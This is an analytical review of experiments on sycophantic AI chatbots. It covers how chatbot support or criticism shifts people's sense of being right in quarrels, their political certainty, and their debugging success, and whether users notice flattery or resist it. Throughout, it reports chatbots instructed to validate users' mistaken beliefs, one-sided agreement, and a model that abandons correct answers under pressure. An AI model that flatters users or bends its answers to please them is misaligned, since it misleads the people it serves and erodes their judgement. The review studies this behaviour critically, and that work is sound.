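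| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

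Judging from the published figures, people in the live chat rated how right they were at about 4.1 after the chatbot criticized them and about 5.1 after it supported them. The effects were smaller than in the imagined conflicts, perhaps because people already had settled views of their own quarrels. But the conflicts and the chatbots' replies also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that this was the reason.

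Participants reported what they intended to do, and some of the real conflicts may have been over for years. The messages they wrote in the imagined conflicts are slightly closer to behaviour. After criticism, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after support. But participants had been asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which encouraged them to repeat the verdict they had just read.

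People also trusted the supportive chatbot more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. They therefore could not rely on their opinion of the chatbot to notice that it might be misleading them.

### Support compared with criticism

None of the three experiments included a neutral chatbot or a group that used no chatbot. Each effect in the table therefore combines two influences:

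measured effect = effect of support + effect of criticism

Here, each chatbot's effect is measured against what people would have thought without either one, and the effect of criticism is how far it lowered their sense of being in the right. If people in the live chat would otherwise have rated themselves at 4.1, the supportive chatbot accounts for the whole difference, but if the rating would have been 5.0, nearly all of it comes from the critical chatbot. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

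Another team with some of the same members, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), did build a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, they used a second step to remove approving language from its replies. In a 1,099-person study of conflicts, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This suggests that criticism may have produced part of the effect in the *Science* experiments. However, the study did not report how far people felt in the right, and someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

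The missing comparison also makes it harder to find out who resists flattery. Suppose Nina ignores a chatbot's criticism but accepts its praise, while Paul accepts the criticism and ignores the praise. Both could show the same difference between support and criticism, although only Paul resists flattery. If high scores on a questionnaire such as Briñol and colleagues' Resistance to Persuasion Scale had predicted a smaller effect in the live chat, it might have been because high scorers ignored the criticism.

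### Who was affected?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone" ("anyone" in the preprint) can be susceptible to sycophantic AI, not only people who are already vulnerable. Part of their evidence is that the effects hardly changed when they adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity, personality, attitudes to AI and use of AI. But that adjustment can't show who was affected, because random assignment had already made the two groups similar on average. The effects would have hardly changed even if they came entirely from one type of person.

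Cheng and colleagues ran about 21 tests per outcome of whether traits and other factors changed the chatbot's effect, and corrected for the risk of chance findings. Among the traits, only attitude to AI remained significant after correction, and only for one outcome in one experiment. In that experiment, participants imagined a conflict and the tone of the reply varied. Each extra point of positive attitude to AI increased the reply's effect on how much participants felt they were in the right by 0.3 points. In the live chat experiment, the same test was not significant even before correction (p = 0.08).

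The results for willingness to repair suggest that attitudes to AI may matter more than this implies. The preprint reports that for each extra point of positive attitude, the loss of willingness was 0.21 points larger in the imagined conflicts and 0.20 points larger in the live chat. Neither result was statistically significant after the correction, but the correction treats each experiment separately, so it doesn't account for the two samples producing nearly the same number.

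The published standard errors suggest that attitudes to AI had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If so, support rather than criticism in the live chat lowered willingness to repair by about 0.2 points among people whose attitude to AI was one standard deviation below average, and by about 0.8 points among those one standard deviation above. This rough calculation uses results that stood out among many, so it probably exaggerates the difference.

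Another reason for caution is that participants answered the questions about AI after reading the reply or finishing the chat. Someone who accepted the chatbot's verdict may have come away with a better opinion of AI. Favorable attitudes toward AI would then correlate with feeling in the right among people who received support, and with feeling in the wrong among people who received criticism. The chatbot's effect would look larger among people who like AI, even if their earlier attitudes had made no difference.

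Ibrahim and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by testing prior trust in AI advice in a three-week study of 1,364 people. Neither this trust, agreeableness, nor the strength of people's social networks changed the effects on the four main outcomes. However, the sycophantic chatbot differed significantly from the neutral one on only one outcome, how inclined people were to seek advice from it instead of from friends and family. The study therefore provides little evidence about who is more likely to feel in the right after a quarrel.

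The other moderator Cheng and colleagues reported was perceived objectivity. In the experiment that labelled replies as human or AI, people who saw the adviser as more objective showed a larger effect on both outcomes, by 0.72 points for feeling in the right and 0.52 for willingness to repair. But they rated objectivity after reading the advice, and people may call an adviser objective when they agree with it, which would produce the same pattern. The result is therefore weak evidence that people who already believe chatbots are objective will be easier to flatter.

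The labels provide better evidence, because Cheng and colleagues assigned them at random. An AI wrote all the replies, but half the participants believed that a person had written theirs. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI rated its moral trustworthiness 1.09 points lower and its quality 0.64 points lower, but support and criticism affected their judgements about as much as they affected the other group's. Judging by the published averages, the label made almost no difference to how much supportive replies, compared with critical ones, made participants feel they were in the right, with a margin of error of about half a point either way.

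Trusting an adviser less therefore gave people little or no protection in this experiment. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that warnings lowered people's trust in a flattering chatbot without reliably reducing its effect. A user who says "I never trust what chatbots tell me" may sincerely distrust them and still be no harder to sway. But this experiment changed only what people believed about the source, so it can't rule out that years of distrusting AI make a person more resistant.

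### Could the live chat have identified resistant people?

Anat Perry, a social psychologist who wrote a commentary on the *Science* paper, says of sycophancy that "we're not really aware of these dangers" (Scientific American, *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*). The experiments show a danger but don't test whether people are aware of it.

Suppose Cheng and colleagues had asked people before the live chat how well they would resist flattery. Whether 800 people would have been enough to show that the answers predicted resistance depends on the precision of the results. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the interval for feeling in the right gives:

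standard error = (1.26 − 0.81) ÷ (2 × 1.96) = 0.115

The standard errors in the preprint's more detailed models are similar, at 0.116 to 0.124.

The coefficient *d*, which measures how much the effect changes with self-rated resistance, also has a standard error of about 0.115. If half the participants rate themselves one standard deviation above average and half one standard deviation below, each half has 400 people, and the effect in each has a standard error of about 0.163. The difference between the two effects then has a standard error of about 0.23. The halves are two standard deviations apart, so the standard error per standard deviation is half of that, or 0.115. The result is the same if self-ratings vary more smoothly.

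To have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the usual 5% level, a true change in the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the extra margin):

smallest change likely to be detected = 2.8 × 0.115 = 0.32 points

This is nearly a third of the average effect. The calculation assumes equal groups, self-ratings unrelated to which chatbot people got, and a similar spread of answers at every level of self-rated resistance. The table shows what changes of different sizes would mean if people who rated themselves more resistant were moved less.

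| Change in effect per standard deviation | Effect on people who rate their resistance low | Effect on people who rate it high | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.13 | 0.93 | 14% |
| 0.20 | 1.23 | 0.83 | 41% |
| 0.32 | 1.35 | 0.71 | 80% |

"Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above average. In the last row, people who consider themselves easy to sway shift almost twice as much as people who consider themselves resistant. A difference that large would be useful for deciding whom to protect, but the live-chat study would have had a one-in-five chance of missing it. The study would probably have missed a difference half as large. It would take about 3,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that smaller difference.

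Other features of the study would have made an effect even harder to detect. If self-rated resistance had been one of 21 traits and had to reach significance on its own after correction for multiple comparisons, the smallest change the study was likely to detect would have risen to about 0.45 points. For willingness to repair, that threshold was 0.38 points even without correction, more than three-quarters of the average effect of 0.49. If the questionnaire had a reliability of only 0.6, a true change of 0.32 points would show up as about 0.25.

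The same calculation applies to the traits Cheng and colleagues did measure. Their personality questionnaire has only two questions for each of five traits, so it could easily have missed a modest influence of personality. In the live chat, whether the chatbot sided with users or against them changed the average judgement of a broad sample of adults, but a minority who moved a lot could have produced that change. The claim that almost anyone can be susceptible is plausible, but the absence of significant moderators adds only limited support.

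### When sycophantic advice moves people the other way

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied a much wider set of decisions in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and found a more reassuring result. They gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including dividing money with a stranger, investing in a fund and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or chatted with an AI for up to four minutes before deciding.

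The ordinary chatbot in this experiment was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning. If people had taken this at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. To see whether they did, Conlon and Schwardmann compared how far the chatbot moved each side, in standard deviations:

change in gap = shift of those leaning up − shift of those leaning down

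= −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

The chat moved both sides towards the middle and closed roughly a fifth of the gap between them, which was about one standard deviation without the chatbot. Accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer.

Sycophancy still had an effect. When the chatbot was instructed to make users feel confident in their leaning, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the gap shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from no change. Conlon and Schwardmann think that information outweighed flattery with the ordinary chatbot, since choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or raised more opposing considerations.

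The two sets of experiments are compatible, because they differ in several ways that could matter:

- **What the comparison was.** Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatting with not chatting. Cheng and colleagues compared support with criticism, so their results don't show whether people would have judged their quarrels better without a chatbot.
- **What the chatbot could add.** A chatbot can tell someone how tax brackets work, but it knows about a quarrel only what the user chooses to tell it. The supportive chatbot in the live chat mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies.
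- **How one-sided it was.** The ordinary chatbot in the decision tasks still devoted 38% of its considerations to the other side. The supportive chatbot in the live chat had instructions to believe that the user had done nothing wrong.
- **What was at stake for the user.** Few people's self-respect depends on how much they invest in a fund, but admitting fault in a quarrel can be painful.

To check how realistic their supportive chatbot was, Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from their live chat. Both models endorsed users' actions about as often as the supportive chatbot had, but they were continuing conversations that the experimental chatbots had begun, which may have influenced their replies. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models on the opening messages for their own tasks. All of them favoured the user's leaning, but none as strongly as the version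 with extra sycophancy.

The model doesn't explain the difference between the findings. Half of Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations used GPT-4o, the model behind both chatbots in the live chat, and those conversations also made choices converge. The effect didn't differ significantly between moral and other tasks either. However, the moral tasks were mostly about sharing money or supporting a policy, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm when people's identities are involved.

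In a survey, 249 researchers predicted the result. Although 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart, it brought them closer together. Their mistake resembles one that may explain the third-person effect, which is exaggerating how easily messages sway others. The survey may have encouraged the mistake by drawing attention to sycophancy before the researchers made their predictions.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people can correct for flattery when they know roughly how much to expect:

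remaining influence = actual slant − expected slant

Suppose an ordinary chatbot overrates every business plan by two points out of ten. A user who knows this can subtract two points and learn something from the score. If a new version overrates plans by five points and the user still subtracts two, they will be too optimistic by three. On this account, knowing how the chatbot behaves protects people, and someone could know this without thinking of themselves as hard to flatter.

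In line with this, the choices of people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those of less frequent users (p = 0.02). But this compares the ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, so frequent users may have been more willing to take its advice. A better test would be whether extra sycophancy influenced them less. Because frequent users chose to use AI often, they may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to having learnt to discount its praise.

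## Do users notice flattery and its influence on them?

People can discount a chatbot's flattery only if they know it is there. Dan Jurafsky, senior author on Cheng and colleagues' study, says in a Stanford University article (2026) that "users are aware that models behave in sycophantic and flattering ways." But someone can know this and still take a particular compliment at face value. Noticing flattery is also a separate skill from noticing its influence, because someone can recognise a compliment as flattery and miss that it has made them more certain.

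### Why agreement looks unbiased

Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, on how people judge a chatbot that agrees with them about politics. They report the results in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o in the first experiment. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, another with a version told to validate their views, and a third with a version told to question their beliefs. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated their support for gun control and how certain they were.

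In the second experiment, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with GPT-5. The third, with 1,183 people and three models, separated one-sided facts from validating language.

Talking with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking with the disagreeable ones did the opposite. Yet people viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Both kinds were biased, because they were instructed to respond to the user's opinion in a particular way, whatever it was. People recognised the bias only when it went against them, as naive realism would predict.

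A rating of bias does not quite measure whether people noticed the agreement, though. Someone who thinks the case for gun control is obvious may notice that the chatbot agrees with everything they say and conclude that it is well informed, without realising that the agreement was unwarranted. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants also said, unprompted, that the chatbot was objective or unbiased, although some of them may have been describing the version that criticised them.

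### Novices who missed the difference

Political questions often have no agreed answer that would show the chatbot had gone too far. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task with known mistakes. They asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to fix two programs, each of which trained a model to make predictions and contained four planted errors. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each.

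Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. One had instructions to support the student's beliefs even when they were mistaken, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected mistakes. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not significantly different from no improvement.

In interviews afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any differences between the chatbots. Seven described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot's agreeableness or its failure to suggest alternatives. Five noticed other differences, such as tone or formatting, and twelve, half the students, noticed none. The paper's headline figure, that 71% did not notice the sycophancy, combines these last two groups.

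Students also thought they had improved the program less with the sycophantic chatbot, and rated it lower for helping them consider alternative ideas. This is weak evidence that they noticed a difference, because the results were only modestly significant (p = 0.04 and 0.02) and came from a set of eight questions. Students' ratings of how helpful, reliable and enjoyable the two chatbots were did not differ significantly.

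Several students noticed a difference but blamed themselves for it. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions. The second explanation may be partly right, but the corrective chatbot raised problems without being asked.

A general awareness of sycophancy seems to have helped little. When the interviewers asked about chatbots in daily life, twelve students told stories of chatbots contradicting themselves in order to agree. The paper labels each student's comments, which makes it possible to check whether these twelve were the ones who spotted the sycophancy in the experiment:

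| Students | Noticed sycophancy in the experiment | Did not notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Told such a story about daily life | 4 | 8 |
| Did not tell such a story | 3 | 9 |

The numbers are far too small to rule out a link, and some students in the bottom row may have encountered sycophancy without describing it in these terms. But eight people who could describe it from their own experience failed to recognise it after spending a quarter of an hour with it.

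The design helps explain why, because Bo and colleagues built the two chatbots to behave alike unless the student was wrong. A student could recognise the sycophancy directly only by realising that the belief the chatbot had just endorsed was false, and a student who realised that would probably not have held the belief. One participant said that it is easy to identify wrong information in a field one knows well, but that they could not tell in this task. Familiarity with machine learning did not predict who noticed, but all the students were novices, so their expertise varied little.

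### What outside readers see

People can easily recognise sycophancy when they read somebody else's conversation. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked three samples of about 290 people to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. In the second and third samples, the chatbot had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user's view.

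The final scale has eight items in three groups. Uncritical agreement covers the chatbot supporting the user's viewpoint, not disagreeing and not questioning assumptions. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to win the user's favor. Excitement covers enthusiasm for the conversation.

Raters gave the flattering chatbots much higher scores than the challenging ones (d = 2.32). If both sets of scores are bell-shaped with equal spreads, a random rating of a flattering chatbot would be higher than a random rating of a challenging one about 95% of the time. Each rater read only one conversation, so none of them compared the two side by side.

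This appears to contradict the findings about users. Rathje even supplied the conversations for these samples, though they were about moral and personal matters rather than politics. The studies differ in at least three ways that could explain the contrast.

The raters had no stake in the conversation. When a chatbot tells someone they were right to skip a friend's wedding, an outside reader may think the user behaved badly and find the support excessive. The user, who already believes the decision was justified, thinks the chatbot has understood the situation. Sycophancy blindness is the failure to notice sycophancy in one's own conversation when outside readers of the same text can see it.

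The studies also asked different questions. Rehani and colleagues gave their raters a list of specific behaviours to look for, while Bo and colleagues asked students an open question, so the students had to think of agreeableness themselves. Some items on the list are purely descriptive. A chatbot told to agree should score higher on "Supported A's viewpoint" than one told to object, even if the rater sees nothing wrong with its support. Telling two chatbots apart on this scale is therefore easier than judging that one went too far. Rathje and colleagues' question about bias is closer to the harder judgement.

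Lastly, the raters had more obvious signs to go on. The chatbots they read about either flattered or challenged people, whereas both of the students' chatbots could sound friendly, since the corrective one might praise an idea before pointing out its flaws.

A fair test of sycophancy blindness has to ask users and outside readers the same questions about the same conversations. Comparing separate studies cannot show how much of the difference between the two groups comes from being the person flattered.

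Raters who used the scale also responded differently to different kinds of sycophancy. Those who saw more obsequiousness thought worse of the chatbot, but those who saw more excitement thought better of it. Uncritical agreement had a mixed relationship with their opinions. Raters who perceived more sycophancy also tended to perceive more empathy, so a chatbot that agrees warmly, without lavish compliments, may seem kind instead of sycophantic.

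### Users' approval is a poor warning sign

People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the supportive chatbot more than the critical one, so they did not have distrust as a warning of flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how people rate four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was the ordinary model, and another was told to put accuracy before agreement. A mildly sycophantic version looked for reasons to support the user but could still raise concerns, and a strongly sycophantic one put agreement before accuracy.

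On standard tests, three of the versions behaved as follows:

| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy when the user pressed for another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Told to be accurate | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to one of the four versions and had them discuss three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Another 198 people got feedback from one of the versions on two emails they had written.

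People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly differently from the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version in each study, the margin of error for each comparison is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so the studies could have missed moderate differences. But people clearly did not turn against the strongly sycophantic version, which gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

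This doesn't prove that users failed to notice the flattery. Naveed and Fain asked about respect, trust and satisfaction, and someone can notice flattery and still enjoy it. Participants also had little chance to see the difference in accuracy, because they were discussing opinions and their own writing rather than answering test questions. Each person used only one version, so they could not compare it with the others.

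As in the political conversations, people reacted to a chatbot that disagreed with them but not to one that agreed too much. If the ordinary model already agrees with most of what people say, they would notice being corrected but not a little more agreement. This explanation is also compatible with outside readers being able to tell the chatbots apart, since half of those readers were looking at a chatbot that openly challenged the user.

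The study found less influence than Rathje and colleagues did. Which version people talked to did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions, although people who talked to the accurate version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who talked to the ordinary version. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly either. In this setting, a participant who said flattery had not changed their mind might well have been right.

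### How some users catch a chatbot flattering

Some users recognise sycophancy in their own conversations. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found posts by searching for 73 words connected with sycophancy, so the collection shows how people notice flattery but cannot show how common it is to notice it.

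The simplest clue of flattery was stock praise, such as a reply that opens by calling an ordinary question brilliant. Other methods took more effort. One user suggested deliberately weak business ideas and found that the chatbot endorsed them all. Some pretended to be someone else, or compared the answer with other chatbots, search results and books. Others noticed that the chatbot changed its position when they reworded the question.

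Except for looking for stock praise, these methods all supply a comparison that a single conversation lacks. Maria, who quarrelled with her sister, can open a new conversation, describe the quarrel as if she were her sister, and see whether the chatbot now takes the sister's side. If it supports both women in turn, she has good evidence of flattery, even if she doesn't know who was right. She still won't know how much the first conversation changed her mind, because she can't find out how she would have felt without it.

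These methods also depend on users being suspicious, and people who think the chatbot is unbiased have little reason to test it. Stock praise is also the easiest sign of flattery for a developer to remove. A chatbot that stopped calling questions brilliant could still agree with bad business plans, and users who had learnt to look for compliments might trust it more.

### Noticing a change in one's own judgement

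Influence may be harder to notice when people help produce it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied this with GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had set up the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

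The assistant affected both what people wrote, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion. The assistant makes some opinions easier to express than others, without presenting an argument for the writer to accept or reject. When writers later look back on their reasoning, they find sentences they chose themselves.

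Flattery can work similarly. If a chatbot keeps developing the user's side of a quarrel, the user may remember the resulting arguments as their own. However, the writing assistant was not sycophantic, because it promoted the same view whatever the writer believed.

To find out whether participants noticed the assistant's influence, the researchers asked them if it had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument". This covers more than a change of opinion. Someone who used a good phrase from the assistant to support a view they already held could truthfully agree. Someone whose opinion had shifted slightly might think only of their argument and disagree. The answers therefore can't be compared directly with the change in opinion. Douglas and Sutton avoided this problem by using the same scale for both.

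People may also misjudge which of several sources influenced them most. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then an AI-written summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. At each stage, they rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The researchers made some summaries and reviews positive and others negative, so that the two sources sometimes conflicted.

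Participants consistently ranked the customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summaries, but the summaries sometimes influenced their ratings more. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance.

The participants may not have been mistaken, because they ranked the sources by helpfulness, not influence. Suppose someone rates the camera 3 out of 5 from its description, 5 after a glowing summary, and then 4 after reading mixed reviews. The summary moved the rating by two points and the reviews moved it by one. That person could reasonably call the reviews more helpful, since they corrected an exaggerated first impression. Researchers would have to ask people about a source's influence to show that they underestimate it.

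The order of the sources mattered most in this experiment. The AI summaries had more influence when people read them first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. If advice about a quarrel works the same way, a friend's opinion could still change the mind of someone who had already asked a chatbot. But the participants had no attachment to the garbage bags, whereas the friend would have to contradict something the user wanted to believe.

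People can also be wrong about which side a chatbot took. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) sorted participants' changes of belief by the side the AI had taken. Participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases, strengthened a belief the AI supported in 28.7%, did not change in 22.1%, and moved away from the AI's position in 19.3%. The distribution was noticeably different when the researchers sorted the same answers by the side participants thought the AI had taken.

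Someone who misreads the AI's position can misjudge its influence even if they know exactly how their opinion changed. Suppose an investor asks an AI about a risky fund and takes the answer as neutral when it actually leans towards buying. If she then becomes keener on the fund, she will attribute the change to her own judgement. This mistake is more likely when sycophancy takes the form of omission, because an answer that leaves out the objections can still sound balanced.

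### Does noticing flattery go with resisting it?

The student experiment offers a few hints that noticing flattery may not make people less affected by it, which would weaken the most obvious reason to teach people to notice it. Two of the seven students who described the sycophantic behaviour had relied on the sycophantic chatbot's bad advice. One of them had spent much of the session trying to make irrelevant code work, and said "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". The two students described the sycophancy after using both chatbots, so they may have recognised it only in hindsight.

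Frequent chatbot users showed the reverse pattern. They were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, but it seemed to harm them less. Before and after using each chatbot, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), and the researchers scored how much confidence they placed in the right answers. If the analysis coded light chatbot use as 0 and heavy use as 1, the published coefficients give:

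effect of sycophancy on light users = −21.6 points

effect of sycophancy on heavy users = −21.6 + 17.2 = −4.4 points

Heavy users may have learnt protective habits, such as asking for alternatives, without recognising particular answers as flattery. However, the 17.2-point difference has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 34, and the simpler measure of how many statements students got right showed no such difference. The published standard error also implies a p-value of about 0.04, but the paper reports one below 0.02. The study had 24 students, only nine of whom used chatbots less than daily, so the result justifies little more than further research.

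A larger experiment measured noticing and resistance in the same people. *AI Watchdog* (2026) studied dark patterns, or manipulative techniques, in conversations with AI. About 150 participants could flag anything manipulative they noticed, and the researchers recorded how often they complied with the manipulation. Participants had also taken a test of how susceptible they were to misinformation.

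Those who did better on the test flagged more of the manipulation (r = 0.19, p = 0.02), but they did not comply significantly less (r = −0.07, p = 0.37). The sample of 150 people was too small to establish whether people who are better at spotting manipulation are also better at resisting it. The 95% interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.23 to 0.09, so the test could predict resistance as well as it predicts noticing. The researchers also chose this analysis after the experiment, which makes a chance finding more likely.

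Another result from *AI Watchdog* is more informative because it compares experimental conditions. One way of helping people during the conversation made them comply less, but it did not measurably increase how much they flagged or how aware of manipulation they said they had been. So people can become more resistant without becoming better at reporting what they are resisting. By contrast, the warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested changed people's opinion of the chatbot but did not reliably change its influence on them.

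### Comparing perceived and actual influence person by person

No published study appears to have tested whether the people who say a chatbot influenced them least are the ones it influenced least. This is harder to test than whether self-rated resistance predicts the effect of flattery, because only people who have used the chatbot can say how much it influenced them. Researchers therefore can't compare them with unexposed people who gave the same answers.

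One solution is to have each participant discuss several topics with a flattering chatbot and several with a neutral one, in random order. The difference between a person's average certainty on the two sets estimates how flattery affects that person. Naveed and Fain's participants each discussed three topics, but always with the same version of the chatbot, which rules out this comparison.

The estimates would be noisy, because people are more certain about some topics than others for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. With *k* topics for each chatbot, the reliability of a person's estimated response is:

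reliability = τ² ÷ (τ² + 2σ²/*k*)

Here τ is the standard deviation of people's true responses to flattery, and σ is the standard deviation of one person's certainty from topic to topic. Low reliability weakens any correlation with perceived influence:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Suppose τ is 0.5 points, σ is 1 point and the true correlation between perceived and actual influence is 0.5, so people have a fair idea of how much flattery affects them.

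| Topics with each chatbot | Conversations per person | Reliability | Correlation the study would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

A study with one topic per chatbot could therefore make people seem to have little insight into their own susceptibility when they actually have a fair amount. Errors in measuring perceived influence would weaken the correlation further. Adding participants would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias, so researchers would have to estimate the measures' reliability and adjust for it.

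In long experiments, participants may notice after several conversations that one chatbot always agrees with them. Their later answers would then show how people respond to flattery they expect, which may differ from how they respond at first.

### Self-ratings taken after a flattering conversation

Asking people about their resistance after they have talked with the chatbot may be unreliable, even though they then know what its flattery is like, because the conversation can change how they see themselves. Rathje and colleagues found that people who talked with sycophantic chatbots became more inclined to consider themselves better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Noshin and colleagues estimate from keywords that 0.26% of the Reddit users in their collection worried that constant praise gives people an inflated view of themselves.

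Being hard to flatter is also desirable. If flattery raises people's opinion of their resistance in the same way, a rating taken afterwards combines two things:

rating afterwards = rating beforehand + increase caused by flattery

An increase of the same size for everyone would not change how people rank. The trouble comes if the people who are most affected by flattery also gain the most self-regard from it. In this invented example, each person's rating of their own resistance, from 1 to 10, rises by one point for every five points that flattery adds to their certainty of being right:

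| Person | Rating beforehand | Added certainty | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Ruth | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Sam | 4 | 15 | 7 |
| Tess | 3 | 20 | 7 |

Before they are flattered, all four people judge their relative resistance correctly, from Omar, who rates his highest and is swayed least, to Tess, who rates hers lowest and is swayed most. Afterwards they give identical ratings, so a researcher who asked only then would conclude that people can't tell who resists better. If being swayed by flattery raised self-regard slightly more, Tess would rate herself the most resistant of the four.

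The same problem affects comparisons between oneself and others. In a survey on the third-person effect or the bias blind spot, a flattering conversation could widen the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate others just by improving their opinion of themselves. Researchers can check for this by randomly assigning people to a flattering or a neutral chatbot and then asking both groups how well they resist flattery. If the flattered group rates itself as more resistant, the flattery is partly causing that belief.

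## Do expertise and accurate self-assessment protect?

One of Bo and colleagues' students said that wrong information is easy to spot in a field one knows well. If so, people who know a subject should be harder to mislead about it. People who can tell which of their own answers are doubtful should also do better, because they know when to listen to a chatbot and when to ignore it.

The evidence on expertise and accurate self-assessment comes from experiments on persuasion, where a chatbot argues for its own position, and on reliance, where an AI gives advice that is sometimes wrong. None of these experiments tested flattery, so their results apply to flattery only as far as the situations are similar.

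### Investors and a persuasive chatbot

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to rank three real but unnamed pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The data participants saw could support any order. They then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance, whatever the participant thought, so the experiment tested persuasion.

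The chatbot used the same facts about the companies with everyone, but for half the participants it connected its arguments to their circumstances, such as their job, age or income. This raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Average perceived influence also rose, from 4.46 to 5.20 on a scale from 1 to 7, but people rated the chatbot as no more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. So the group that was influenced more also felt more influenced, on average. Influence was easier to notice here than after a conversation about a quarrel, because participants had recorded their first ranking and knew whether they had changed it.

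Before the conversation, participants described their investment experience as beginner, intermediate, advanced or expert. Rahman and colleagues compared the 152 people in the lower two categories with the 88 in the upper two. The last column gives p-values corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Measure | Beginner or intermediate | Advanced or expert | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 52.0% | 38.6% | 0.18 |
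| Movement towards the chatbot's ranking (−4 to 4) | 1.40 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Gain in confidence (points on a 100-point scale) | 8.8 | 4.0 | 0.04 |
| Perceived influence (1 to 7) | 5.14 | 4.29 | 0.006 |
| Moral trust in the chatbot (0 to 7) | 4.75 | 5.46 | 0.01 |

The movement score counts how many places the companies shifted towards the chatbot's order. Someone scores 4 if they start with the reverse of the chatbot's order and end up adopting the chatbot's.

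Average movement towards the chatbot's ranking estimates the chatbot's influence, even though everyone in the experiment used a chatbot. The researchers rotated the chatbot's ranking through all six possible orders regardless of what participants had chosen, so people who reordered the companies for their own reasons would, on average, end up no closer to it. Comparing this movement between the two groups is close to the test for a moderator, but with self-rated expertise instead of self-rated resistance.

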